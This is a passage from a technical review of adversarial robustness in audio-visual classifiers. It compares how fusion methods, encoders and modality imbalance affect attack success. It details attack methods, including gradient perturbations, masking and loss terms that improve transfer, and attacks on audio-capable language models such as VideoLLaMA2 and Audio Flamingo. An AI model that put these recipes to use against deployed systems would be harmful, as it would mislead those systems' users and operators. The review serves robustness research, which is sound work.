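|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Kinetics, 400 actions | accuracy | 19.7% | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | mini-Sports | accuracy | 22.1% | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | mini-AudioSet | mAP | 0.291 | 0.221 | 0.365 |
| Peng and colleagues | VGGSound | accuracy | 44.3% | 31.0% | 49.1% |
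| Peng and colleagues | CREMA-D | accuracy | 52.5% | 41.9% | 51.7% |

On three of the five datasets, a network trained jointly on both streams does worse than one trained on the better stream alone. The joint network could always match the better stream by giving the other one zero weight, so the problem must be in the training. Wang and colleagues found that the joint network fits the training clips better but does worse on new clips. On Kinetics, the sound network overfits the most and the picture network the least.

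The overfitting-to-generalisation ratio divides the growth of the gap between validation loss and training loss by the fall in validation loss. If training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 while validation loss falls from 2.2 to 1.7, the gap grows by 0.5 and validation loss improves by 0.5, so the ratio is 1. If the sound and picture streams have different ratios, a single training schedule suits both poorly. Gradient Blending builds on this idea by weighting the training signals for the sound, the picture and their joint prediction. On Kinetics it gives the picture a weight of 0.63 and the sound 0.01, and on mini-AudioSet 0.38 and 0.24, with the rest going to the joint prediction.

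Peng and colleagues explain how a leading stream can slow the other's learning. The gradient that reaches each encoder contains the same factor, p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct class after fusion. In a two-class example where the sound contributes 0.5 to the correct class's lead, the sound alone would give p = 0.62 and a factor of −0.38. If the picture already contributes 4.0, the lead is 4.5, p is 0.989 and the factor is −0.011. The sound encoder then receives a gradient about 34 times smaller, although its own evidence is still poor. The picture encoder receives the same small factor, but it has already done most of its learning.

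To see what each encoder had learned, researchers froze the encoders of a jointly trained VGGSound network and trained a new classifier on each. Both encoders did worse than encoders trained alone, and the gap was larger for the picture encoder. *BalanceBenchmark* (2025), a survey of this imbalance, reports the same pattern on CREMA-D.

As this explanation predicts, slowing the leading stream's gradient raises the joint network's accuracy on CREMA-D, from 51.7% to 59.0%, or to 61.9% with random noise added to the gradients. But the noise alone raises it to 60.2%, so the improvement is weak evidence that starvation of one stream was the cause. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, adds a second intervention that randomly drops the leading stream's features during training.

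The leading stream isn't necessarily the more informative one. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose that a network comes to rely on whichever stream it learns from fastest. They gave a network two images of each handwritten digit, one grey and one coloured. The colour almost determined the digit in the training set, but not in the validation set. A network trained on the grey images alone reached 99.1% accuracy, while the joint network reached only 45.3%. Part of that loss comes from averaging the outputs of the joint network's grey and colour branches, but a training method that balanced the two still reached 91.0%.

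They measure a branch's reliance on the other stream by how much accuracy it loses without that stream, as a fraction of its accuracy with both. In a network that recognises hand gestures, the colour-video branch lost 63% of its accuracy without access to depth, while the depth branch lost 1% without access to colour video. As a control, they trained networks on two copies of the same input. The differences in reliance between the branches were then symmetric around zero, so neither copy had a systematic advantage. With different inputs, the average difference was about 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the task. In their test with two views of 3D objects, a stronger penalty on the size of the weights made the imbalance worse.

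Chance and early training also affect which stream becomes weaker. In a theoretical analysis of joint training, *Modality Competition* (2022) proves that the network learns only some streams, those that correlate more with the random starting weights of their encoders. According to *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), theoretical work has found that joint training can go through a phase when the network learns from only one stream. The phase ends, but it leaves a bias that adjusting the gradients cannot fully correct.

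A network may rely less on one stream because that stream carries less useful information. In *Diagnosing and Re-learning for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) added white noise to the sound of CREMA-D, so that it carried little information about the emotion. Every existing balancing method they tried then did worse than ordinary joint training, because it pushed the network to learn from the noise. They propose checking, for each stream separately, how well its features cluster by class on training clips and on validation clips. A large difference between the two indicates that the encoder has learned all it usefully can or has overfitted. *Beyond Forced Modality Balance* (2026) also argues against making all streams contribute equally.

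### Does a pretrained picture encoder decide the preference?

Pretraining might explain the conflicting results on Kinetics-Sounds through the mechanism Wu and colleagues propose. Pretraining gives the model a head start on the picture, whereas a model trained from random weights may learn the sound faster.

Yang, Wei and colleagues' classifier, which preferred sound, very probably started from random weights. Wei, Li and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with theirs, trained a ResNet18 classifier from scratch on the same 31 classes and reached 65.0%, close to the sound-preferring classifier's 64.3%. They say they followed earlier studies in training from scratch on Kinetics-Sounds and using pretrained encoders on UCF101. *AIM* (2025) follows the same convention. Tian and Xu's classifier, which had a pretrained picture encoder, did much better with the picture than with the sound.

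This fits the hypothesis, but the two classifiers differ in other ways. Tian and Xu's sound encoder works on waveforms, and its accuracy on sound alone is much lower than that of Yang, Wei and colleagues' classifier. A poor sound encoder could make a network rely more on the picture whether or not the picture encoder is pretrained. Yang, Wei and colleagues provide some evidence that the sound encoder matters. When they replaced their own with a transformer and kept ResNet18 for the picture, the advantage of sound alone over picture alone shrank from 25.0 points to 6.8.

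Wang and colleagues' results show that training from scratch doesn't always favour the sound. On the full Kinetics dataset, their 152-layer picture network trained from scratch reached 77.8%, compared with 19.7% for their 50-layer sound network. Kinetics has about 240,000 training clips, more than ten times as many as Kinetics-Sounds, and its 400 actions weren't chosen for being audible. With enough clips, a picture encoder evidently doesn't need pretraining to outperform a sound encoder.

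Pretraining could matter more on Kinetics-Sounds because neither stream has a large natural advantage there. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on each encoder's features and found that their accuracy differed by an average of only 3.8 points over five training runs. *Balance-aware Sequence Sampling Makes Multi-modal Learning Better* (2025) reported a 4.7-point lead for the picture after ordinary joint training, at 54.0% against 49.4% for the sound. With gaps this small, modest changes to the encoders or the training might change which stream is weaker.

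These differences are much smaller than the 25 points that Yang, Wei and colleagues found by removing one stream at a time. Training a new classifier on an encoder's features shows what information they contain, while removing a stream shows how much the original classifier depended on that stream. The sound and picture features could be about equally informative even though the last layer relies mostly on the sound.

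None of these studies varies only the picture encoder's starting weights and then attacks each stream separately. Wu and colleagues trained their gesture network both from scratch and from weights pretrained on Kinetics, but compared only the accuracies, 79.8% and 83.2%. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) comes closer to the question, although it involves neither sound nor attacks. It studied small transformers that learn from examples in their input. When the network first trained on one kind of input alone, the variety of classes in that input had the stronger effect on this ability, but when both kinds trained together from the start, the other input had the stronger effect. The paper concludes that one input dominates because of the order of training and the layout of the sequence, not because of the input itself. However, the comparison changes both the order of training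 and the point of fusion.

A clean test would train the same audio-visual network twice, once with random initial weights in the picture encoder and once with pretrained ones, and repeat both runs with several random seeds. It would need to measure how much the network relies on each stream separately from attack success, because pretraining may also change how steeply the features respond to the input. Yang, Wei and colleagues tested joint attacks on UCF101, using three streams derived from the video. The attacks lowered the accuracy of the classifier trained from scratch by at most about five points, to 39.6%, while one of them cut the pretrained classifier's accuracy to 24.7%, even though it had started higher. A pretrained picture encoder could therefore make the picture easier to attack both because the network relies on it more and because the encoder itself is more fragile.

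### Dense and convex classes

In 2022, Li and colleagues tried to explain fragility by how each class's clips are arranged in feature space. They expected a class to be robust if its clips lie close together and the region the classifier assigns to it has no dents or holes.

Their density measure starts from the average feature vector of a class and the distance of every clip from it. One ball around the average contains the nearest 80% of the clips, for example, and a larger ball contains all of them. The density of the shell between the two is

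density = clips in the shell / (log volume of the large ball − log volume of the small ball)

In d dimensions, the denominator equals d times the logarithm of the ratio of the radii. Suppose a class has 1,000 clips with 512 features each, and the balls have radii of 8 and 10. If the shell contains 200 clips, the denominator is 114 and the density is 1.75. A class with 2,000 clips, the same radii and 400 clips in the shell has a density of 3.5. The measure therefore rises with the number of clips even if they are no more tightly packed, and class sizes in AudioSet are very uneven. If denser classes are more robust, the reason may be that the network had more examples of them.

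Convexity is measured by mixing the features of two clips from the same class in random proportions and checking whether the classifier still assigns the mixture to that class. The score is the fraction of 2,000 such mixtures that keep the label, so if 1,500 keep it, the convexity is 0.75.

For each AudioSet sound class, Li and colleagues compared convexity and density with the share of clean performance lost under attack. Classes with higher convexity tended to lose less. So did denser classes, some of which were robust despite low convexity. The text describes these correlations from a plot but doesn't give their strength.

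The convexity result may partly reflect how well the classifier recognises a class. A linear layer always assigns a convex region to each class, so a mixture of two correctly classified feature vectors of the same class keeps their label. With such a layer, convexity could fall below 1 only if some clips were already misclassified. Li and colleagues' network has further layers after the features they measure, so non-convex class regions could also lower the score, but the measure doesn't separate the two effects.

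The correlations also concern differences between sound classes, not between sound and picture. Li and colleagues define both measures for either stream, but they report no comparison that tests whether the stream with denser or more convex classes is harder to attack. Such a comparison would still leave out the Lipschitz constant, which describes how far a perturbation of the input can move a clip in feature space. Density and convexity describe only where the clean clips lie in that space, which affects their margins. A class can be dense and convex and still be easy to attack if the encoder turns a faint hiss into a large shift in the clip's features.

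## How do the fusion method and the encoders change the outcome?

The later a network combines sound and picture, the less an attack on the sound seems to damage it. Li and colleagues found this in 2020 by attacking four versions of an AudioSet classifier that combined the two at different points. They also compared audio encoders, but those results are much less certain because the same group later found almost the opposite ranking with a different attack.

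### Early, middle and late fusion

The classifier's audio encoder has ten convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in the spectrogram, followed by two transformer blocks, which relate sounds at different times to one another. A separate convolutional network extracts picture features from the video frames. The early-fusion version attaches these features to the spectrogram, the two middle-fusion versions add them before or after the audio encoder's transformer blocks, and the late-fusion version passes them through their own transformer blocks.

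Li and colleagues attacked each version with a universal perturbation of the sound, using an L2 budget of 0.3.

| Fusion | Clean mAP | mAP with sound attacked | Share of mAP lost | Clean AUC | AUC with sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.41 | 0.07 | 83% | 0.920 | 0.811 |
| Middle, before the transformer blocks | 0.41 | 0.19 | 54% | 0.931 | 0.832 |
| Middle, after the transformer blocks | 0.44 | 0.21 | 52% | 0.970 | 0.865 |
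| Late | 0.44 | 0.27 | 39% | 0.969 | 0.910 |

Early fusion is clearly the worst and late fusion the best, while the two middle versions are nearly tied. A sound-only classifier with the same kind of audio encoder fell from 0.392 to 0.104 at the same attack budget, so the early-fusion network did no better under attack than the sound-only one.

With early fusion, the perturbed sound and the clean picture pass through the same layers, so a change in the sound can also distort what those layers extract from the picture. With late fusion, a change in the sound can't affect the predictions made from the picture, only the sound-based predictions that the classifier combines with them.

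Suppose a late-fusion classifier averages the two streams' probabilities for "dog barking". A clip with a dog gets 0.9 from the sound and 0.7 from the picture, and a clip without one gets 0.1 and 0.2, so the averages are 0.80 and 0.15. If an attack pushes both sound probabilities down to 0.05, the averages become 0.375 and 0.125. The sound probabilities are now equal, so the ranking depends only on the picture, and the dog clip still ranks first. mAP depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't change.

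That protection may depend on the attack being universal. An attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each clip could lower the sound probability to 0.05 for the clip with a dog and raise it to 0.95 for the clip without one. The averages would then be 0.375 and 0.575, so the clip without a dog would score higher. A single fixed perturbation can't easily do both, so a clip-by-clip attack might damage late fusion much more than the table suggests.

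Late fusion also has the most parameters, because it needs a full-size branch for each stream. Its advantage could come from the extra picture layers rather than the point of fusion. A theoretical result in *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) makes this plausible. It gives a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that can flip a late-fusion classifier's label, and the bound rises when each stream separates the classes by a wider margin on its own. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving the middle-fusion networks the same extra picture layers and repeating the attack.

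In 2020, Li and colleagues left attacks on the picture for later work, so their experiments can't show that sound is the weaker stream. They attacked the picture in 2022, but only with middle fusion. We therefore don't know whether late fusion protects equally well against an attacked picture.

### Frequencies, times and classes

Li and colleagues tested which parts of the sound matter most by perturbing only some of the 64 mel bands or only half of the ten-second clip. They used the sound-only classifier, and the results below are for the same L2 budget of 0.3.

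| Part of the spectrogram attacked | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 0.392 |
| All of it | 0.104 |
| Lowest 20 bands | 0.077 |
| Next 20 bands | 0.084 |
| Highest 24 bands | 0.121 |
| First five seconds | 0.171 |
| Last five seconds | 0.169 |

Attacks on the low bands do more damage than attacks on the high ones, as they also did at a budget of 0.1. Li and colleagues conclude that the classifier gets more of its accuracy from low frequencies, but that its low-frequency features are fragile. The two halves of the clip matter equally. With an L-infinity limit, the bands hardly differed, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the attack being too strong to reveal a difference.

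At the budget used in the fusion comparison, perturbing the whole spectrogram did less damage than perturbing only the lowest 20 bands, as it had at the smaller budget. The search therefore missed stronger perturbations at this budget too. The four fusion scores are probably also too high, and the error may differ between networks.

Results vary greatly between classes, which an average over all 527 does not show. The table gives average precision in per cent for some classes, with an L2 budget of 0.1.

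| Class | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | 86.9 | 50.6 |
| Change ringing (church bells) | 86.5 | 0.2 |
| Crowing | 86.3 | 19.6 |
| Civil defence siren | 85.1 | 4.3 |
| Siren | 84.9 | 41.6 |
| Music | 80.5 | 54.7 |
| Speech | 76.5 | 60.5 |
| Smoke detector | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| Sine wave | 42.2 | 41.6 |

Li and colleagues suggest that speech and music are robust because AudioSet has many examples of them, and that a sine wave is robust because its structure is well defined. Neither explanation accounts for every result in the table. Church bells and civil defence sirens also have well-defined structures, but the classifier almost completely lost the ability to rank them. This result is also hard to reconcile with the group's 2022 observation that bells and sirens are more robust than complex sounds. For a platform or a home camera, performance on the few classes it has to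 detect matters more than the average across all classes.

### Encoder rankings depend on the attack

In 2020 Li and colleagues compared their audio encoder with a ResNet and a convolutional recurrent network (CRNN). A ResNet consists of convolutional layers with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. A CRNN follows its convolutions with a recurrent layer, which processes the sound in time order. The ResNet kept the largest share of its clean mAP under attack, and the researchers concluded that convolution is more robust than recurrence or attention.

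They also gave a reason to doubt this. They suggested that the residual links might be "obfuscating the gradients", making the gradient a poor guide to raising the loss. A gradient attack would then fail even though a damaging perturbation existed within the budget, and the network would look more robust than it was.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection*, tested similar encoders using PGD with 20 steps and an L2 budget of 0.1. They included the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), which splits the spectrogram into patches and relies on attention instead of convolutional layers. They also ran FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, and added random Gaussian noise to the spectrogram to check the effect of ordinary noise. All figures are mAP.

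| Audio encoder | 2020, clean | 2020, L2 of 0.3 | 2022, clean | 2022, L2 of 0.1 | 2022, FGSM | 2022, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.352 | 0.214 | 0.382 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.165 |
| CRNN | 0.356 | 0.183 | 0.406 | 0.144 | 0.082 | 0.049 |
| Convolution and transformer | 0.392 | 0.104 | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.164 | 0.056 |
| AST | – | – | 0.411 | 0.263 | 0.260 | 0.248 |

The ResNet was the most robust model in the first study, where it kept 61% of its clean mAP, and the least robust in the second, where it kept 7% under an attack with a third of the budget. This time the researchers concluded that attention is more robust than convolution. Hidden gradients could explain the reversal, but so could the change of attack, because the 2020 perturbation had to work on every clip at once, while the 2022 formula is meant to find the worst perturbation for each clip. The two ResNets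 may also differ in design and pretraining.

The AST result is also suspect. On a spectrogram with 25,600 values, the FGSM budget allows an L2 norm of up to 16, 160 times the L2 attack's budget, yet the two attacks leave AST with almost the same score. For the encoder that combines convolution and a transformer, FGSM does less damage than the L2 attack. Any perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.1 also satisfies an L-infinity limit of 0.1, so FGSM must have missed a stronger attack there.

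Random noise also did more damage than FGSM to every encoder except the ResNet. If the stated noise level of 0.1 is a standard deviation, the noise had the same RMS size as the FGSM perturbation, and an attack that does less damage than random noise of the same size is a poor test of robustness. If 0.1 is the variance, the noise was about three times as large, and the comparison is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues point out that AST's AUC is unusually low even on clean clips, at 0.837 against 0.966 or more for the others, and that this casts some doubt on its robustness.

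Longer optimisation can greatly raise an attack's success rate. Hussain and colleagues trained an attack to lower the probability that VideoLLaMA2 assigned to the correct answer. It flipped 10% of answers after 300,000 updates with 2,000 training examples, and 93% after 500,000 updates with 10,000 examples. A run with only 1,000 examples but 372,000 updates flipped 87%. A low success rate from a single attack setting is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust.

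### Five ways of combining two feature vectors

Tian and Xu kept their encoders and changed only the function that combines the sound features f_a with the picture features f_v:

| Function | Fused vector |
|---|---|
| Sum | f_a + f_v |
| Concatenation | [f_a; f_v] |
| FiLM | α(f_a) · f_v + f_a |
| Gated sum | σ(f_a) · f_v + σ(f_v) · f_a |
| Gated concatenation | [σ(f_a) · f_v; σ(f_v) · f_a] |

Here the dot multiplies matching entries of two vectors, and the semicolon joins two vectors end to end. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so it acts as a gate that controls how much of a feature passes through. FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) multiplies the picture features by numbers that a learned layer α computes from the sound.

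They attacked all five versions with FGSM on MIT-MUSIC, with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 for each attacked stream. Converted from percentages, the numbers of correctly labelled clips out of 104 are:

| Function | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked | More damaging single-stream attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 92 | 37 | 47 | 4 | sound, by 10 clips |
| Concatenation | 92 | 54 | 47 | 16 | picture, by 7 clips |
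| FiLM | 87 | 30 | 41 | 4 | sound, by 11 clips |
| Gated sum | 93 | 35 | 46 | 5 | sound, by 11 clips |
| Gated concatenation | 93 | 47 | 45 | 14 | picture, by 2 clips |

With the same dataset, encoders and budgets, which attack looks stronger depends on the fusion function, but the gaps are small. The reliability of the ten-clip gap for the sum depends on how many clips survived only one of the two attacks, which the totals don't show. If the attacks failed independently, there would be about 50 such clips, and a gap of ten or more would arise by chance about 20% of the time. If there were only 20 such clips, the chance would be about 4%. The two-clip gap for gated concatenation is too small to show on its own which attack is stronger.

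Attacking the picture reduces the number of correctly classified clips by 45 to 48, depending on the fusion function. Attacking the sound reduces it by 55 to 58 with the three functions that add the streams together, but by only 38 with concatenation and 46 with gated concatenation. The ranking of the two attacks therefore changes with the fusion function because the effect of the sound attack varies, while that of the picture attack stays about the same. However, each version appears to come from a single training run, and retraining alone might shift these numbers by several clips.

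One possible reason lies in the final linear layer. After concatenation, the layer has separate weights for the sound and the picture, so training can give the sound smaller ones. After a sum, both streams share the same weights:

s_k = w_k · (f_a + f_v) + b_k = w_k · f_a + w_k · f_v + b_k

The network can then reduce the sound's influence only by making the encoder produce smaller features. On MIT-MUSIC the sound is much less informative than the picture, so a function that makes it easier to reduce the sound's influence should resist sound attacks better. Tian and Xu don't report the learned weights, so this is a guess.

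The paper suggests that more interaction between the streams during fusion may weaken the network against joint attacks. The table only partly supports this. Gated concatenation lets each stream change the other's features, which a plain sum doesn't, yet it gets 14 clips right under the joint attack, compared with 4 for the sum. Whether the fused vector keeps the two streams separate seems to matter more than how much they interact.

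### How a gate passes on an error

With a sum or with concatenation, an attacked sound can outvote the picture but can't change what the picture contributes. A gate makes that possible. Suppose one feature is evidence for "dog barking" and another for "siren", and an attack changes only the sound:

| | Dog feature | Siren feature | Dog's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, clean | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sound, clean | 2 | 0 | 2 |
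| Sound, attacked | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Picture after the clean sound's gate | 2.64 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Picture after the attacked sound's gate | 1.50 | 1.91 | −0.41 |
| Sum, with attacked sound | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Gated sum, with attacked sound | 1.50 | 4.55 | −3.05 |

With the clean sound, the gate is σ(2) = 0.88 for the dog feature and σ(0) = 0.5 for the siren feature. With the attacked sound, the dog's gate falls to 0.5 and the siren's rises to 0.95. The gated visual features then favour the siren, even though the picture hasn't changed.

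In Tian and Xu's network, such gates can do only limited harm. Both encoders end in layers that never output a negative number, so every gate stays between 0.5 and 1. The attacked sound can therefore at most double one picture feature relative to another. In the example, a picture whose dog feature was more than twice its siren feature would still favour the dog. This may be why gating changes the sum's results by only a clip or two.

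FiLM has no such limit, because its multipliers come from an ordinary linear layer and can be large or negative. A multiplier of −1 would turn the picture's evidence for the dog into evidence against it. The sound rescales the picture, but not the other way around. Even so, FiLM lost 57 clips to the sound attack, about the same as the plain sum's 55, so FGSM either worked without exploiting these multipliers or failed to find a way to exploit them.

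Tian and Xu compared the five functions only under FGSM. MIM does far more damage than FGSM to the concatenation version at the same budget, and it might also change how the five functions rank.

### Fusion by attention

In attention-based fusion, the network divides the sound and the picture into pieces called tokens and computes a weight for each token in each clip. A softmax makes the weights add up to one, so giving the sound more weight leaves less for the picture. For example, if a picture token has a score of 1 and a sound token a score of 0, the picture gets 73% of the weight. If an attack raises the sound token's score to 3, the picture's share drops to 12%. An attacker can therefore make the sound misleading and also increase its weight.

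Hussain and colleagues measured attention scores in VideoLLaMA2, whose language model processes sound and picture tokens together. On clean inputs, the average score is 9.0 for sound tokens and 15.5 for picture tokens. Their perturbation against the audio encoder raises the sound score to 13.6 and lowers the picture score to 14.0. With the perturbation that combines all their objectives, the scores are 29.2 for sound and 13.3 for picture.

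Shifting the model's attention is less effective than attacking the encoder, though. A perturbation trained only to attract attention to the sound raised the sound's score to 21.5 but flipped only 56% of the correct answers on AVQA, compared with 89% for the attack on the encoder. A perturbation trained to draw attention away from the picture flipped 19%. Attracting attention to the sound flipped 40% of the answers when done in the first ten of the model's 28 layers, but only 2% when done in the last ten.

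These perturbations were large. Hussain and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3 to 1.0 on a waveform, and the added noise was louder than the recording, with a signal-to-noise ratio of −1.8 dB for the encoder attack and −6.2 dB for the combined one. Their results show how the effect of an attacked sound can spread through attention, but not how small a perturbation would be enough to cause this.

Attacking only the picture can also make a classifier with attention less accurate than it is with the sound alone. Zhao and colleagues attacked the frames of CAV-MAE, a transformer classifier, with a budget of 0.01. PGD cut its accuracy from 82.3% to 31.4% on Kinetics50 and from 65.5% to 36.3% on VGGSound, compared with 46.0% and 51.9% for the sound alone. Zhao and colleagues didn't attack the sound, because their audio processing included steps that block the gradient.

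The same picture attacks lowered the accuracy of VideoLLaMA and VITA by less than three points. Zhao and colleagues link this to how hard it is to attack a language model without access to its weights, which suggests that the perturbations may not have come from these models' own gradients. If so, the small drops don't show that attention-based fusion is robust.

Yang, Wei and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by attacking a transformer and a ResNet18 classifier that concatenates the features, both on VGGSound. Under a joint PGD attack with an L2 budget of 0.5, the transformer kept an accuracy of 32.6%, while the ResNet18 classifier fell from 49.6% to 5.6%. The transformer looks far more robust, but the two networks differ in their encoders as well as their fusion. PGD also did hardly more damage to the transformer than a single gradient step, which left its accuracy at 33.1%,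 whereas the extra steps cut the ResNet18 classifier's accuracy from 15.7% to 5.6%. The transformer may be harder to fool, or PGD may have had trouble finding effective directions for the perturbation, as may have happened with AST.

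## Do the attacks work without access to the target model?

An attacker who has the weights of the target's encoders, but not the rest of the model, can still change most of its predicted labels. In published results, attacks computed on a separately trained surrogate range from almost ineffective to completely successful, depending on how closely the surrogate resembles the target and how the attacker computes the perturbation. If the altered sound is played in a room, it also has to work after being distorted by the loudspeaker, the echoes and the microphone.

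### Surrogates that share the target's encoder

Yang, Lin and colleagues tested whether attacks on a single stream transfer when the attacker doesn't know how the EPIC-Kitchens classifier combines its streams or what the other two inputs contain. For each stream, they took the pretrained encoder, trained a single-stream classifier on top of it and computed a perturbation against that classifier. They then gave the fused classifier the perturbed input and clean inputs for the other two streams. The table compares the resulting action accuracy, in per cent, with the accuracy under white-box attacks.

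| Fused classifier | Clean | Picture, white-box | Picture, transfer | Motion, white-box | Motion, transfer | Sound, white-box | Sound, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Soft voting | 27.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Same encoders, fusion trained on attacked clips | 31.4 | 16.8 | 24.5 | 22.1 | 25.6 | 22.1 | 27.1 |

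In models that fuse their inputs by concatenation, the transferred attacks reduce accuracy to 0.4% or less, so an attacker would gain almost nothing more from knowing the fusion step and the other inputs.

The surrogate and the target share an encoder, which makes this test easier for the attacker because the perturbation changes the features identically in both. Only the later layers differ, and those were trained on the same features. Soft voting is an even easier target, since it averages single-stream classifiers built on these encoders.

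The classifier in the last row uses the same encoders but keeps most of its accuracy under the transferred attacks. Corrupted features therefore flip a label only if the fusion step acts on them. White-box attacks damage this classifier more than transferred ones do, so knowing the fusion step helps the attacker here.

An attacker could realistically have the encoder's weights, because many developers build on encoders that anyone can download. Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) studied this situation for models that take only sound in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*. They attacked four public versions of CLAP, an encoder trained to match sounds with text descriptions. Then they tested the altered sounds on three language models that accept audio and have encoders related to CLAP to different degrees.

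The attack used PGD on the waveform against all four CLAP encoders at once, with an L-infinity budget of 0.0025. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 31.6 dB on ESC-50 (50 classes of everyday sounds) and 28.1 dB on UrbanSound8K (ten classes of city sounds). The table shows the share of correctly labelled clips whose labels the attack changed.

| Target | Relation to the attacked encoders | ESC-50 | UrbanSound8K |
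|---|---|---|---|
| Four CLAP encoders | attacked directly | 96.1–97.6% | 82.6–87.4% |
| Audio Flamingo | contains one of them, unchanged | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Pengi | has a fine-tuned CLAP encoder | 49.8% | 50.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | has a separately trained encoder of the same kind | 18.3% | 19.1% |

The attack weakens as the target's encoder becomes less similar to the attacked encoders. Some of the label changes on Audio Flamingo 2 may not be due to the attack's design. The model's accuracy on clean ESC-50 clips is only 49.3%, so many of its correct labels probably have margins small enough for random noise to overcome.

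The three language models differ in more than their encoders, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Torp and colleagues tested this effect separately by fine-tuning one of the CLAP encoders for 20 epochs, with five random seeds. The same perturbations then steered it to the attacker's chosen class only slightly less often than before. Developers therefore shouldn't expect light fine-tuning of a public encoder to stop the attack.

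They also tried replacing the sound instead of perturbing it. A sound generator, guided by gradients from the CLAP encoders, produces a new sound, such as a meow or gunshot, that CLAP misclassifies. This method flipped 69.2% of Audio Flamingo 2's correct labels on ESC-50. However, the model recognised only 18% of the generated sounds even without the guidance, so the 69.2% was calculated from a small share of the clips. They used two other audio networks, not human listeners, to check that the sounds still belonged to the original class. A replacement sound doesn't meet the usual limit on perturbation size, but an uploader who controls the soundtrack could still use one.

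### Eight classifiers trained on the same clips

Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested how well attacks transferred between the eight audio-visual classifiers they had trained on Kinetics-Sounds. Each stream's encoder was either a ResNet or an older convolutional network (VGG for one stream and AlexNet for the other), and the fusion step either added or concatenated the features. The paper is inconsistent about which stream used VGG.

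A joint FGSM attack was computed on one classifier that used VGG, AlexNet and concatenation. It succeeded on 78.3% of clips against that classifier and on an average of 31.7% against the other seven classifiers.

The 31.7% may greatly overstate the effect of the transferred attack. Zhang and colleagues define the success rate as the target's misclassification rate and don't say whether they excluded clips that the target mislabels without an attack. Tian and Xu's classifier, which also used 27 Kinetics-Sounds classes, mislabels 27.6% of clean clips. If the seven targets have similar error rates on clean clips and the success rate covers all test clips, the attack adds only about four percentage points. If the success rate covers only clips that the target first labelled correctly, the attack accounts for the full 31.7%.

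Masking parts of the clip while computing the perturbation helps the perturbation transfer to other classifiers. The attacker makes several copies of the clip, masks random moments in each, and combines the gradients. A perturbation that works on all the copies can't depend on one moment or on how the surrogate responds to it. Masking only the sound raised the success rate on the other seven classifiers by up to 3.8 points, masking only the picture by up to 9.3, and masking both by up to 13.8. Masking too much reduced transfer, because the copies no longer contained enough information.

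The picture probably matters more here because these classifiers seem to rely on it more. In a test without an attack, masking the picture hurt performance by 12.3 points more than masking the sound. Masking both streams at the same moments also did more damage than masking them at different moments, presumably because neither stream could then supply what was missing from the other.

More optimisation doesn't always make an attack transfer better. MIM was the most damaging attack in Tian and Xu's white-box tests, but with one surrogate that combined its features by adding them, it scored 2.3 points below FGSM's 31.5%. Iterative FGSM, which repeats the FGSM step, transferred less well as the number of steps grew. Extra steps can fit the perturbation to quirks of the surrogate that the target models don't share.

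### Steadier features and mismatched streams

Zhang and colleagues designed two additions to the loss to improve transfer. One, the temporal-invariance loss, is meant to direct the attack at features that persist throughout the clip. In a video of a barking dog, for example, the dog's fur is visible all the time, while its open mouth appears only briefly. The method is based on the assumption that other networks are also more likely to rely on the persistent features.

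The loss measures how much the average feature value varies over time:

L_R = Var_t[mean(f_a(t))] + Var_t[mean(f_v(t))]

Here f_a(t) and f_v(t) are the sound and picture features at moment t, computed from the attacked clip after transformations such as masking or blurring. The encoder's features at each moment are averaged into one number, and Var_t is the variance of those numbers over time. For example, averages of 2, 5, 2 and 3 have a variance of 1.5, which falls to zero if the perturbation changes all four to 3. The attacker tries to make L_R small.

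The average can stay the same while the individual features change. If two features have values of 4 and 0 at one moment and 0 and 4 at the next, their average is 2 both times. A low L_R therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack has found persistent features.

The modality-misalignment loss measures how similar the sound features are to the picture features. The paper describes it as their cosine similarity, which is

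L_M = (f_a · f_v) / (‖f_a‖ · ‖f_v‖)

The formula printed in the paper divides by the absolute value of the dot product. That would always give 1 or −1, and its gradient would be zero wherever it is defined, so the researchers presumably used cosine similarity instead.

Suppose a clip's sound features are (3, 1) and its picture features are (2, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.99. If an attack changes the sound features to (0, 3), the similarity falls to 0.45. The attacker also tries to lower this similarity, so that the two streams appear to show different events.

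Zhang and colleagues chose this loss after comparing four existing attacks. The attacks that transferred better also left the sound and picture features less similar. This is weak evidence that the lower similarity improves transfer, because the comparison covers only four attacks and a stronger attack could cause both effects.

The full attack maximises the usual classification loss L minus the two new terms:

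maximise L − λ₁ · L_R − λ₂ · L_M

The combined attack, which weights its terms by λ₁ and λ₂, has an average success rate of 95.2% across all eight classifiers when its perturbations come from one surrogate. That average includes the surrogate itself, but even if the attack succeeded on every clip against the surrogate, the average against the other seven would still be 94.5%. The temporal loss alone beat PAM, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, by 15.7 points.

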